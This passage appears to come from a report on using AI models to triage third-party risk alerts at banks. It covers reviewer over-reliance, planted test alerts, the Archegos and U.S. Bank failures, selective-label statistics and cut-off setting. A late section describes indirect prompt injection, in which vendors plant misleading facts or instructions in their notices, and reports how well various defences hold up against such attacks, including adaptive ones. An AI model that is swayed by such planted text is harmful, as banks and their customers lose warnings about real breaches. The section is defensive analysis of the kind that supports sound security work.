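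The remedy can still include help from the AI. *RareLens* cites earlier work in which the model gathered and organised information before the clinician reviewed it, with good results. In the 2026 study of clinical diagnosis by people and a language agent, accuracy improved whether the AI's input came during the doctor's reasoning or after it. A sensible compromise for alerts is to let the assistant collect the contract, the register entry and the source text, but hide its verdict until the reviewer has chosen "material", "not material" or "unsure".

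This extra step takes time, and reviewers may not like it. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance. If the step adds two minutes to each of 30 daily alerts, it takes an hour a day. A bank could restrict it to alerts with a large possible loss, plus a random share of the rest. The bank could also use the random share to measure how often reviewers recognise material alerts unaided and how often the recommendation changes their minds for better or worse, which are the quantities in the earlier formula.

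### The reviewer's screen

A summary can mislead by leaving something out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. Summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that people wrote with AI help saved effort and read more consistently. Reviewers cannot detect an omission from the summary alone, so they should see the original text beside it.

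Placing the evidence nearby also makes checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A highlighted sentence from page 14 of a 60-page contract, shown with the surrounding text, lets the reviewer confirm in seconds that Corvane once traded as Pellbrook, while a link to the whole contract does little to help.

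For the Corvane case, a useful screen would include:

- the leak-site entry in full, with its time and web address, above any summary
- the assistant's explanation of the match to Corvane
- the customer data Corvane holds, and the date when someone last confirmed that record
- the exact terms of any search that found nothing
- buttons for accepting and overruling that take the same effort

The wording of a recommendation also matters. *The message matters* found that changes to a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected cancers when cancers were rare. "No evidence found in three searches" is more accurate than "no risk identified", and probably less reassuring. A bank should test such phrases on its own reviewers, because the cancer experiments cannot show which works best for vendor alerts.

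### Planted test alerts

Airports already test screeners by using software to project a false image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. The software notifies screeners immediately if they detect the image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must have further training, as Becker and colleagues describe.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real images contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets with immediate feedback raised detection in the real images without increasing false alarms. In an experiment with eye tracking and two kinds of target, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, removing about a quarter of the misses.

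Planting targets of only one kind helped people find more of that kind but not of the other. A bank that plants only fake sanctions matches should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting a vendor's failing finances. The planted alerts need to include old company names, dull-looking notices about subcontractors and cases in which the assistant confidently recommends dismissal.

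Planted images also made up a large share of the total, a sixth in the first experiment and a quarter in the eye-tracking one. For a team with 200 real alerts a week, the same shares would mean 40 to 67 planted alerts, or seven to 11 hours of extra reading at ten minutes each. Few small teams could spare the time, and nobody has shown that one planted alert a week would improve reviewers' attention.

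Planted alerts are easier to justify as a measurement. If reviewers recognise 40 of 50 planted alerts, their recall on such alerts is probably between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. This estimate is imprecise but far better than an assumption. The software should reveal each planted alert as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone calls a vendor about an invented breach. Managers should be careful about tying pay or discipline to the results. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the technique, warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

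### Workload limits

Overload makes these problems worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are most likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. REFINE cites research linking overload in security teams to poorer triage. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI risk, warns of rubber-stamping and missed anomalies in high-volume banking work but offers no measurements.

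Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for alerts and a proper check takes ten minutes, so they can handle 36 a day. If 60 arrive and the manager expects an empty queue by evening, each alert gets six minutes, and the reviewer will probably save time by not opening the source text. A daily cap of 36 per reviewer would keep the other 24 in the queue, marked as unread.

Firms can watch for signs that the cap is too high. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers disagree with the assistant less often as the day goes on. Neither sign proves carelessness, since the model may have improved or the day's alerts may have been simple, but either is a good reason to recheck a few of the cases and give the reviewer a break.

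### Archegos and the authority to act

Recognising a warning achieves little if the reviewer cannot make anyone respond. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which drew on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records, shows this in unusual detail. The bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that managed one man's fortune, defaulted in March 2021. The bank's monitoring did raise the alarm, though no AI assistant was involved.

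Credit Suisse used two main limits for Archegos. One applied to potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank might lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the least likely extreme losses. The other applied to losses in a specified market shock.

| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Severe market shock | More than $600 million | $250 million |
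| 22 July 2020 | Severe market shock | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Milder market shock | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

Staff saw these breaches and explained them away. The bank had changed its method for calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and both risk teams had come to doubt the results for all clients. They discounted the measure even though they were still responsible for enforcing its limit. When the shock test also showed large breaches, the business side asked to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a milder one called "Bad Week". The independent risk team agreed, but Archegos was still over its limit.

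One credit analyst did what a good reviewer should and told his supervisor that the business's own risk team lacked experienced staff and was run by a salesperson still learning the job. That person had previously covered Archegos in sales. The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk adequately. When they raised the problem with the team again, they were told it was making progress.

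In September 2020, a new senior committee at Credit Suisse discussed Archegos at its first meeting. The bank had created the committee after losing $214 million on another fund, partly to catch this kind of problem. The committee set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss Archegos again for almost six months. Early in 2021, the independent risk team lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its potential-exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for the new rating allowed $10 million. The team also doubled the market-shock limit to $500 million.

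The bank's commercial relationship with Archegos influenced its response. In February 2021, the independent risk team suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion of collateral. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked for $750 million and got $500 million, largely by relabelling surplus collateral that Archegos already held at the bank. Engineers had calculated that the bank's existing rules for Archegos's other trades would require an extra $3 billion. The investigation found no evidence that the business gave the independent risk team that number.

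The committee met again on 8 March and decided to move Archegos to stricter collateral rules within a couple of weeks. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of surplus collateral, with approval from both risk teams. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, two days before it defaulted.

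Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. Archegos had met every collateral call, even in the turmoil of early 2020, and probably deceived Credit Suisse about its wider positions. The Paul Weiss investigation still concluded that the risks were conspicuous and that staff had the information they needed. In its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021), Credit Suisse accepted the findings and promised to correct the failings in its risk management.

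A filter with perfect recall would have changed little, because reviewers had been receiving the warnings for months. The calculation also needs to include the share of recognised alerts that the firm acts on in time. If a bank recognises 76% of material alerts and acts in time on half of those, it benefits from only 38% of material alerts.

A first reading, a better screen and planted alerts do not improve that last factor. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals on roles come closer to doing so. They recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should review it, and that firms remove targets that discourage scrutiny. A bank could also make the safe response to a breached limit automatic, by stopping new trades after a fixed number of days unless someone independent of the business signs an exception with an end date. A proposal to change the limit or soften the test would go to someone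 more senior than the person who wants the alert to go away.

Reviewers need the authority to act on an alert as well as to overrule the software. If a vendor-risk specialist can overturn the assistant's dismissal of the Corvane alert but needs the mailing manager's consent to stop the next file transfer, they still have to persuade that manager on a Friday night. The bank can avoid this by authorizing the specialist in advance to suspend transfers for 48 hours without that consent.

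Training labels drawn from Credit Suisse's files would also be misleading. From July 2020 to February 2021, the files would have shown repeated breaches with no loss, so a model trained on them could learn to treat the next Archegos alert as routine.

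## Measuring what the filter hides from reviewers

Investigators could reconstruct the ignored warnings about Archegos because Credit Suisse's staff had received them, discussed them and left records. When an AI assistant closes an alert, the only record may be a log entry that nobody reads. A bank must investigate some of the closed alerts to find out how many were material, but it has little reason to do so in its daily work.

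Suppose a large bank receives 1,000 third-party risk alerts a week, of which 20 are material. Its assistant has a recall of 95% and closes 80% of the harmless alerts.

| | Material | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Closed | 1 | 784 | 785 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Reviewers investigate the 215 escalated alerts and, if they make no mistakes, find the 19 material ones. The bank can calculate the filter's precision, which is 19 out of 215, or about 9%. It can't calculate recall, because it doesn't know that there were 20 material alerts in total.

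A second bank might have a much worse assistant that also escalates 215 alerts, 19 of them material, but closes 20 material alerts instead of one. Its recall is 19 out of 39, or 49%. Reviewers at both banks would see the same number of alerts and find the same number material, so their managers would receive identical reports.

If the bank's file of known material alerts contains only those the assistant escalated, the assistant will score 100% when tested on it, no matter how many other material alerts it hid from reviewers.

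### Selective labels and verification bias

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with that paper's main example, bail. A court can observe whether the defendants it releases commit another crime before trial, but it never learns what the detained defendants would have done. Lending has the same gap, since a bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit repayment and financial auditing among the areas where researchers have encountered the problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the problem arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that system is supposed to improve.

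Alerts are easier to study than bail decisions in that an investigator can usually still establish whether a closed alert was material, while nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. This makes the problem closer to "verification bias", which medical statisticians have studied under that name since at least 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test looked abnormal.

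*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a cancer scan. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

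The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. If 50 of 75 biopsies found cancer after an abnormal scan, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. If 5 of 40 biopsies found cancer after a normal scan, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably have it. The scan's recall is then about 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A bank would violate this assumption if it relied on closed alerts that staff reopened because something looked odd. Those alerts are more likely to be material than the rest, so scaling up from them would overstate the number of misses. The bank needs to choose at random which closed alerts to reopen.

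The institution also needs to investigate sampled closures as thoroughly as escalated alerts. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a related bias that can push results in either direction when two groups of patients get different definitive tests. If reviewers spend an hour on an escalated alert but two minutes on a sampled closure, they will probably overlook misses and overstate the assistant's recall.

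A model can rank investigated cases fairly well and still do worse than guessing on the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from heart traces which patients needed a procedure to restore blood flow. They measured how often each model ranked a patient with a problem above one without, where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test, but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients. The comparison is imperfect because the untested group was scored on a different outcome, a serious heart event or death within 30 days, which can have other causes.

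Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to information the models never received. Doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal trace when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal traces are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained on them can learn that a normal trace is a sign of illness. For vendor alerts, the equivalent might be an unremarkable notice that someone investigates only because a colleague phoned with a concern. A model trained on the notice without any record of the call would wrongly learn that unremarkable notices signal risk.

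### How retraining can entrench a blind spot

Leaving unreviewed closures out of the training data stops the assistant from learning its own guesses, but the data still lacks the material alerts it wrongly closed. Suppose the one material alert that the assistant misses each week always uses a vendor's former name. After 13 weeks, the remaining records contain no material alert that uses a former name. A version retrained on them will probably miss these alerts too, and the next quarter's records will have the same gap.

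Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can leave a model as far from the correct one as its settings allow. In their example, every case is positive, with nine in ten belonging to one type and one in ten to another. A model that accepts only the rarer type receives no outcomes for the common one. Retraining then makes it wrongly predict, with as much confidence as it can, that the common type is negative. If it had been trained on all the outcomes, it would have learned to treat both types alike.

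This example was built to show how bad the problem can get, so it doesn't show how often retraining goes wrong in practice. The proposed remedy uses the true outcome where one exists and assumes the worst within a plausible range for every other case. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. The remedy requires some knowledge of how likely the unobserved cases are to be positive, which a bank could get by investigating a random sample of closed alerts.

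### What a clean sample proves

Over 13 weeks, the assistant in the example closes 10,205 alerts, including 13 material ones, and escalates 247 material alerts. The bank picks 600 of the closed alerts at random, investigates them fully and finds none that are material.

A result of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. If a share *p* of the closed alerts is material, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include none is

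(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about

*p* = 3 / *n*.

For 600 alerts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the false omission rate. Half a percent of 10,205 alerts is about 51, so the bank may have missed as many as 51 while finding 247. The sample therefore shows only that recall is at least about 83% (247/298), although the true figure is 95%.

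A sample with no material alerts isn't very reassuring either. With 13 material alerts among 10,205, a random quarterly sample of 600 will include none of them a little under half the time, one just over a third of the time, and two or more about one time in six.

| Misses found in 600 | Best estimate of all misses | Estimated recall | Upper bound on misses | Recall at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
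| 0 | 0 | 100% | 51 | 83% |
| 1 | 17 | 94% | 81 | 75% |
| 2 | 34 | 88% | 107 | 70% |
| 3 | 51 | 83% | 132 | 65% |

A single alert moves the estimated recall by five or six points. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability. In their cancer example, finding two cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans would give a corrected recall of 77%, finding one would give 87%, and finding none 100%. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%. In a heart-scan study with 32 known misses, changing that count to 25 or 40 moved corrected recall by only about three points.

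So a sample works best when it finds a fair number of misses, but a good filter leaves few to find. A recall of 90% allows at most 27 misses in the quarter, and supporting that figure would take a sample of about 1,100 alerts with no misses. Supporting 95% would take about 2,350 alerts with no misses. But if the assistant's recall really were 95%, a sample that large would be free of misses no more than one time in 20. A bank that wants to prove a high recall should plan for a sample large enough to tolerate several misses.

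Combining four clean quarterly samples of 600 would also help. Together they would support a recall of about 95% for the year, provided that neither the assistant nor the mix of alerts had changed in ways that made the earlier samples out of date. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing 600 alerts takes 100 hours a quarter, or nearly eight hours a week, though a full investigation would often take longer than ten minutes.

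These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every material alert in the sample. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 600 provides about as much evidence as a perfectly reviewed clean sample of 480. The upper bound then rises to about 64 misses, and the supported recall falls to 79%.

The sample must also include every kind of alert that reviewers don't see. The assistant may have closed some alerts because they matched no vendor, merged others into old cases, or failed to read them. If the bank samples only low-scoring alerts, it could never select the Pellbrook alert, which the assistant closed before scoring.

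### Comparing ways to test closed alerts

A random sample of closed alerts can estimate the total number of misses, but it catches few of them. In the example, each closed alert has about a 6% chance of selection, so the sample will on average find fewer than one of the 13 misses. Other methods find more misses or cost less, but most cannot estimate the total.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
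|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Recall on all alerts received during the run | Misses that reviewers also overlook, or performance after conditions change |
| Random sample of closed alerts | An upper bound on misses | A precise recall when misses are rare |
| Heavier sampling of critical vendors | A tighter bound where a miss would cost most | Much about the vendors it samples lightly |
| Below-threshold testing | Whether the cut-off is too high | Misses that received very low scores or no score |
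| Planted alerts | Whether the filter handles known types of case | How common those types are, or types nobody thought of |
| Second independent model | Individual misses, at a modest cost in reading | Misses that both models share |
| Tracing real incidents | Definite misses and their causes | Misses that never led to a visible incident |

#### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the bank records the assistant's decisions but does not act on them, and people review every alert. This is the most direct way to measure recall, because reviewers investigate the alerts that the assistant would have closed. They should not see the assistant's decisions until they have made their own.

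In the example, two weeks of alerts would include 40 material ones. If the assistant would have escalated 38 of them, its true recall is probably between 83% and 99%. Thirteen weeks at the same rate would narrow the range to about 92% to 97%. But reading 1,000 alerts a week at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, more than four full-time jobs. A bank that wants triage may not have those people to spare, so the shadow run will probably be short and leave the recall uncertain.

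#### Heavier sampling of critical vendors

The bank can check a larger share of the alerts that would be most harmful to miss. Suppose 1,205 of the 10,205 closed alerts concern critical vendors. A simple random sample of 600 would include about 71 of them, and if reviewers found no misses in the sample, the upper limit on misses among critical vendors would still be about 51. If the bank instead samples 300 alerts from critical vendors and 300 from the rest, and reviewers again find no misses, that limit falls to 12, but the limit for the other vendors rises from about 51 to 90.

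The bank has to weight the two groups differently when it adds up the results. Each miss among the critical vendors represents about four in that group, while each miss among the others represents 30. If the bank weighted all 600 alerts equally, it would count each miss among the other vendors as 17 misses instead of 30.

How the bank groups alerts for sampling matters as much as the arithmetic. Corvane, the printing supplier, would be in the lightly sampled group because the bank does not class it as critical. If the assistant failed to match the Pellbrook alert, the alert would not be linked to any vendor. A better design would also sample heavily from unmatched alerts and from alerts about vendors that hold customer data.

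#### Planted alerts

Planted alerts can test the filter as well as keep reviewers attentive. Staff write a realistic alert that should be escalated, put it into the feed and check whether the assistant escalates it. Nobody has to investigate the alert because staff already know the right answer. If the assistant escalates 95 of 100 planted alerts, its recall on alerts of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%.

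The result depends heavily on which alerts staff think to plant. If 90 planted alerts give a vendor's current name and ten give a former name, an assistant that fails on every former name could still score 90%. The bank should therefore report each type separately. A planted alert naming Pellbrook Mailing would have exposed the gap in the vendor register before any criminals did, but only if someone at the bank had thought to test former names.

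#### A second independent model

A second model can read the closed alerts and pick out those it would have escalated. If it recognises 90% of material alerts, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first model, reviewers would read about 520 of the 10,205 closed alerts and find about 12 of the 13 misses. A random sample of 600 closed alerts would contain fewer than one miss on average.

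Running the second model on the escalated alerts as well gives an estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

total material alerts ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

The first model found 247. The second would find about 234, including 222 of those 247. The estimated total is 247 × 234 / 222, or about 260, which is correct.

But two models are seldom fully independent. If the second catches only three of the 13 misses, the estimated total falls to 250 and the first model's recall appears to be nearly 99%. Two systems that rely on the same vendor register would both fail to match Pellbrook, so the second model should use different records. The bank should also keep its random sample, since only the sample can reveal misses that both models share.

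#### Tracing incidents back

When a vendor reports a problem, the bank can search its closed alerts for an earlier warning. A careful investigator who started from Corvane's letter would find the Pellbrook alert from the previous Friday, and then the missing name in the register. The search has to include former names and old web addresses, or it will fail for the same reason the original match did.

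Such a search takes little work and shows exactly what went wrong, but it finds only misses that lead to a visible problem. If four of the 13 misses surface within a year, the bank knows that its recall for the quarter was at most about 98% (247/251). A random sample puts an upper limit on the number of misses, and therefore a lower limit on recall, so using both methods gives the bank a range for recall.

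### Setting a cut-off with conformal risk control

The methods above measure an assistant after someone has chosen its cut-off. Conformal risk control uses past alerts to choose a cut-off that keeps the expected share of misses below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* for any error that never increases as a system becomes more cautious.

For alerts, the bank starts with *n* alerts that it knows to be material and the score the assistant gave each one. It then picks the highest cut-off that satisfies

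(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target,

where *m* is the number of known material alerts that fall below the cut-off. The 1 added to *m* allows for the possibility that the next material alert will also be a miss.

With a target of 5% and no known misses, the rule requires 1 / (*n* + 1) to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 19. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes the rule as a budget of (*n* + 1) times the target. With 19 known alerts, the budget is one miss, which is reserved for the unseen next alert. With 39, the budget is two, so one known alert may fall below the cut-off. If the lowest scores among the 39 were 0.02%, 0.15% and 0.3%, the bank could set its cut-off at 0.15%.

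With fewer than 19 known material alerts, no cut-off meets the condition, so the method defaults to the most cautious setting, which here means escalating every alert. A bank with a small vendor-risk team could take a long time to collect that many.

Unlike the cost rule, the method does not need calibrated scores, but it does not limit the workload. A poor model may have to escalate nearly every alert to meet the target.

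Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each growth's area on average. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, each time using 1,000 images to set the cut-off. The average share missed was 9.87%.

The bound holds on average across many possible sets of past alerts, so one bank's miss rate may exceed it. If a bank sets its cut-off at the lowest score among 19 known alerts, there is about a 14% chance that its true miss rate is above 10%. With 260 known alerts, the true rate would usually be between about 3% and 8%.

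#### Where the assumptions can fail

The method assumes that the past alerts and the next one are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have arrived in any order. For example, nineteen alerts from a single software failure would be a poor guide to alerts about sanctions or insolvency. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the bound weakens as new cases differ more from old ones, and give a way to reweight the past cases when the difference is known. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that do not meet the assumption. Neither approach helps much with a type of alert the bank has never seen.

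Selective labels can also undermine the calculation. Suppose the bank uses only the 247 material alerts that the assistant escalated last quarter. All of them scored above the old cut-off, so the assistant appears to have missed nothing, and the rule lets the bank raise the cut-off until 11 of them fall below it. The assistant was already missing 13 other material alerts, so it now misses 24 of 260, or about 9%, while the bank believes the figure is below 5%. Repeating the exercise next quarter with the remaining 236 would allow ten more misses and raise the true rate to 13%. The bank therefore needs to take its known material alerts from a shadow run or another source that does not depend on the filter.

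The guarantee holds only if the most cautious setting would keep errors within the target. If the assistant closes unmatched alerts like Pellbrook before scoring them, even a cut-off of zero won't escalate them. The bank would have to send unmatched alerts to a person or accept that the bound does not cover them.

The bound also covers only the filter's own misses. Lowering the cut-off never makes the filter miss more alerts, but it gives reviewers more to check, and they may then miss more themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the standard method can fail badly when greater caution sometimes increases the error, so a bank can't simply apply it to the filter and its reviewers together.

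### How U.S. Bank stopped looking below the line

U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering controls show what can happen when a bank tests its filter and dislikes the result. The case involved software that monitored customers' transactions, not vendor alerts or an AI assistant. The main sources are the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN (the U.S. Treasury's financial crimes bureau) and a statement of facts agreed between the bank's parent company and the U.S. Department of Justice.

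From 2004, the bank used a program called SearchSpace to find suspicious transactions. One part scored how unusual each transaction was and produced a fixed number of alerts a month. The bank reduced that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also ran 22 rules, called queries, and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most.

Staffing largely determined these limits. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets. It used what it called a "triage" process for wire transfers. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly including some duplicates) triggered wire alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

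From at least 2007, the bank checked what it was missing through below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed a sample of alerts that fell just short of the cut-off for several queries. By October 2009, they had tested 47 such alerts that year and filed a suspicious activity report, the notice US banks must send to the authorities, on 17 of them. In a memo to the chief compliance officer, the anti-money-laundering officer gave the rate as 26%, although 17 out of 47 is 36%. He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should be working more alerts.

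Later tests found even more. In November 2011, an employee reported that over the past year, tests of four queries had led to reports on an average of 30% to 80% of the alerts just below the cut-off. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. A cut-off is clearly too high when half the alerts just below it are reportable. The committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts.

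In April 2012, the bank stopped the testing instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who had suggested this explanation admitted that it came from a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. The explanation also ignored the delay before those reviews. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the resources to address.

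A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the fixed limit on scored alerts soon after he arrived in July 2012. In February 2013, the bank replaced the limit with score thresholds chosen to produce about the same number of alerts, 500 a month. The caps on queries stayed until 2014.

Even good below-threshold testing would have missed some of the problem. After an account triggered an alert, the bank's queries could not produce another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. Because the software never created these alerts, they could not appear in any sample of closed alerts.

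The testing also would not have found alerts that investigators closed by mistake. In 2011, an analyst questioned cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender. With a 30-day deadline approaching and no explanation from the bankers who handled the account, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report. Press investigations of Tucker's business appeared that September, and checking them against the bank's closed alerts could have led someone to reopen the case. A jury convicted Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering in 2017.

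Independent testing might have exposed the limits sooner. Since 2008, the OCC had recommended that the bank have the software independently validated. As late as 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to acknowledge reviewing it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

After a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank re-examined six-month periods from before it fixed these problems. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. That is roughly one report for every 11 alerts, far fewer than in the below-threshold tests. Part of the reason is probably that those tests sampled alerts just below a cut-off, which should be the most suspicious of those a bank ignores. The later review also covered non-customers'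 transactions, which the software had never monitored. Below-threshold results can therefore show that a cut-off is too high, but applying their rate to every ignored alert would greatly exaggerate the number of misses.

The Federal Reserve (2018) lists a $528 million forfeiture to the Justice Department and penalties of $185 million from FinCEN and $75 million from the OCC. These amounts overlap, because FinCEN required only $70 million of its penalty to go to the Treasury and counted other payments towards the rest. FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer for failing to prevent the violations.

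## How manipulation, drift and shared suppliers cause missed alerts

An assistant that did well in its shadow run can start missing alerts later, even if nobody changes the cut-off. A vendor may write something that misleads the assistant, the assistant's supplier may replace the model, or a data feed may stop. Several banks may miss the same event because they bought the same software. A quarterly sample of closed alerts would reveal some of these failures months late. It would never reveal a stopped feed, because the sample can't include alerts that never arrived.

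### Text from someone who wants to look safe

Much of what the assistant reads comes from the company it is assessing. Corvane wrote its own breach letter, website and accounts, and has an interest in reassuring the bank. A human reviewer usually allows for that. A language model receives the letter, the bank's policy and the question as one run of text, and may accept a false or slanted statement in the letter as fact or follow an instruction in it as if the bank had written it. Security researchers call it "indirect prompt injection" when someone plants text in outside material to influence a model that will read it.

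Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, define such an attack by whether a claim's author has the authority to settle the question. In one example, a buyer submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record allows $899.99. The order record settles the amount, so the buyer's claim is an attack even if it contains no instruction. They call a lie misinformation when its author does have the authority to settle the question, and detecting it usually takes independent evidence. Corvane is the authority on its own systems, so a false statement that no customer data left them would be misinformation, and a bank that blocked every prompt injection could still wrongly close the alert because of it.

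The researchers, most of them at Amazon, tested seven defences on 90 simulated cases with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. In one of the three settings, the agent was a company's internal assistant and the attackers included the company's vendors.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
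| Repeating the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing suspect text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| The same, plus a planned list of actions | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Limiting the permitted actions | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Checking that evidence supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Accepting key values only from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Detecting and removing suspect text gave the best balance, but it worked mainly against instructions. Under this defence, attacks that pushed the agent towards a different goal succeeded 2.4% of the time, while those that misstated current facts succeeded 12.1% of the time. False facts are hard to detect because they look like ordinary business text.

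Limiting the permitted actions hardly helped, because the attacks altered an action the task required. The same would probably happen in triage. Read-only access would stop a misled assistant from editing the vendor register or sending files to outsiders. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a consumer product with similar controls, where users can grant read and write access separately and another component decides whether each proposed action may go ahead. But a triage assistant has to close alerts as part of its job, so general permission limits would not stop it from closing the wrong one.

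The strictest defence stopped almost all attacks, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. A triage assistant with that completion rate would pass most alerts back to reviewers, which is safe but saves them little work.

Results also vary a good deal between tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on computer tasks, such as fixing software, with hostile instructions planted in the material they had to read. Without defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. On the subset of tasks where agents were most vulnerable, explicit warnings in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Marking outside text cut it by 32.5 points, to about 26%, and separate guard models that screen for harmful content cut it to about 44%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, marking outside text lowered the rate by only 1.4 points. The models, attacks and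 forms of marking all differed, so a bank would have to measure the effect in its own system.

These figures come from attacks written in advance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tested attackers who could see the results and revise their text. Across several defences on one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. A vendor seldom learns how a bank handled its notice, so the higher figure may overstate the risk from vendor notices. However, a determined vendor could buy the same triage product and test its wording on that.

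A check outside the model may be more dependable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and the only one that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's replies before releasing them. The study tested secret leaks, not alert closures, but a bank can apply the same principle by having ordinary code block certain closures whatever the model recommends.

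Under the most useful rule of this kind, the code would block any alert from closing without at least one piece of supporting evidence from a source the vendor does not control, such as the bank's own transfer logs or a regulator's notice. If the only evidence is Corvane's statement that no customer data left its systems, the alert goes to a person. That person may have no better evidence, but can ask Corvane how it knows and stop further transfers in the meantime.

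The rule adds some reviewing time. If 60 of a bank's weekly closures rest only on vendors' statements, reading them at ten minutes each would take ten hours. The bank can estimate this time in advance by counting the closures for which every cited source comes from the vendor. It can also rerun a sample of cases without the vendor's statement. If the assistant then escalates an alert it had closed, a reviewer should read the statement. The changed decision does not prove manipulation, because many such statements will be honest explanations of false alarms.

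### Changes in the model, the prompt and the world

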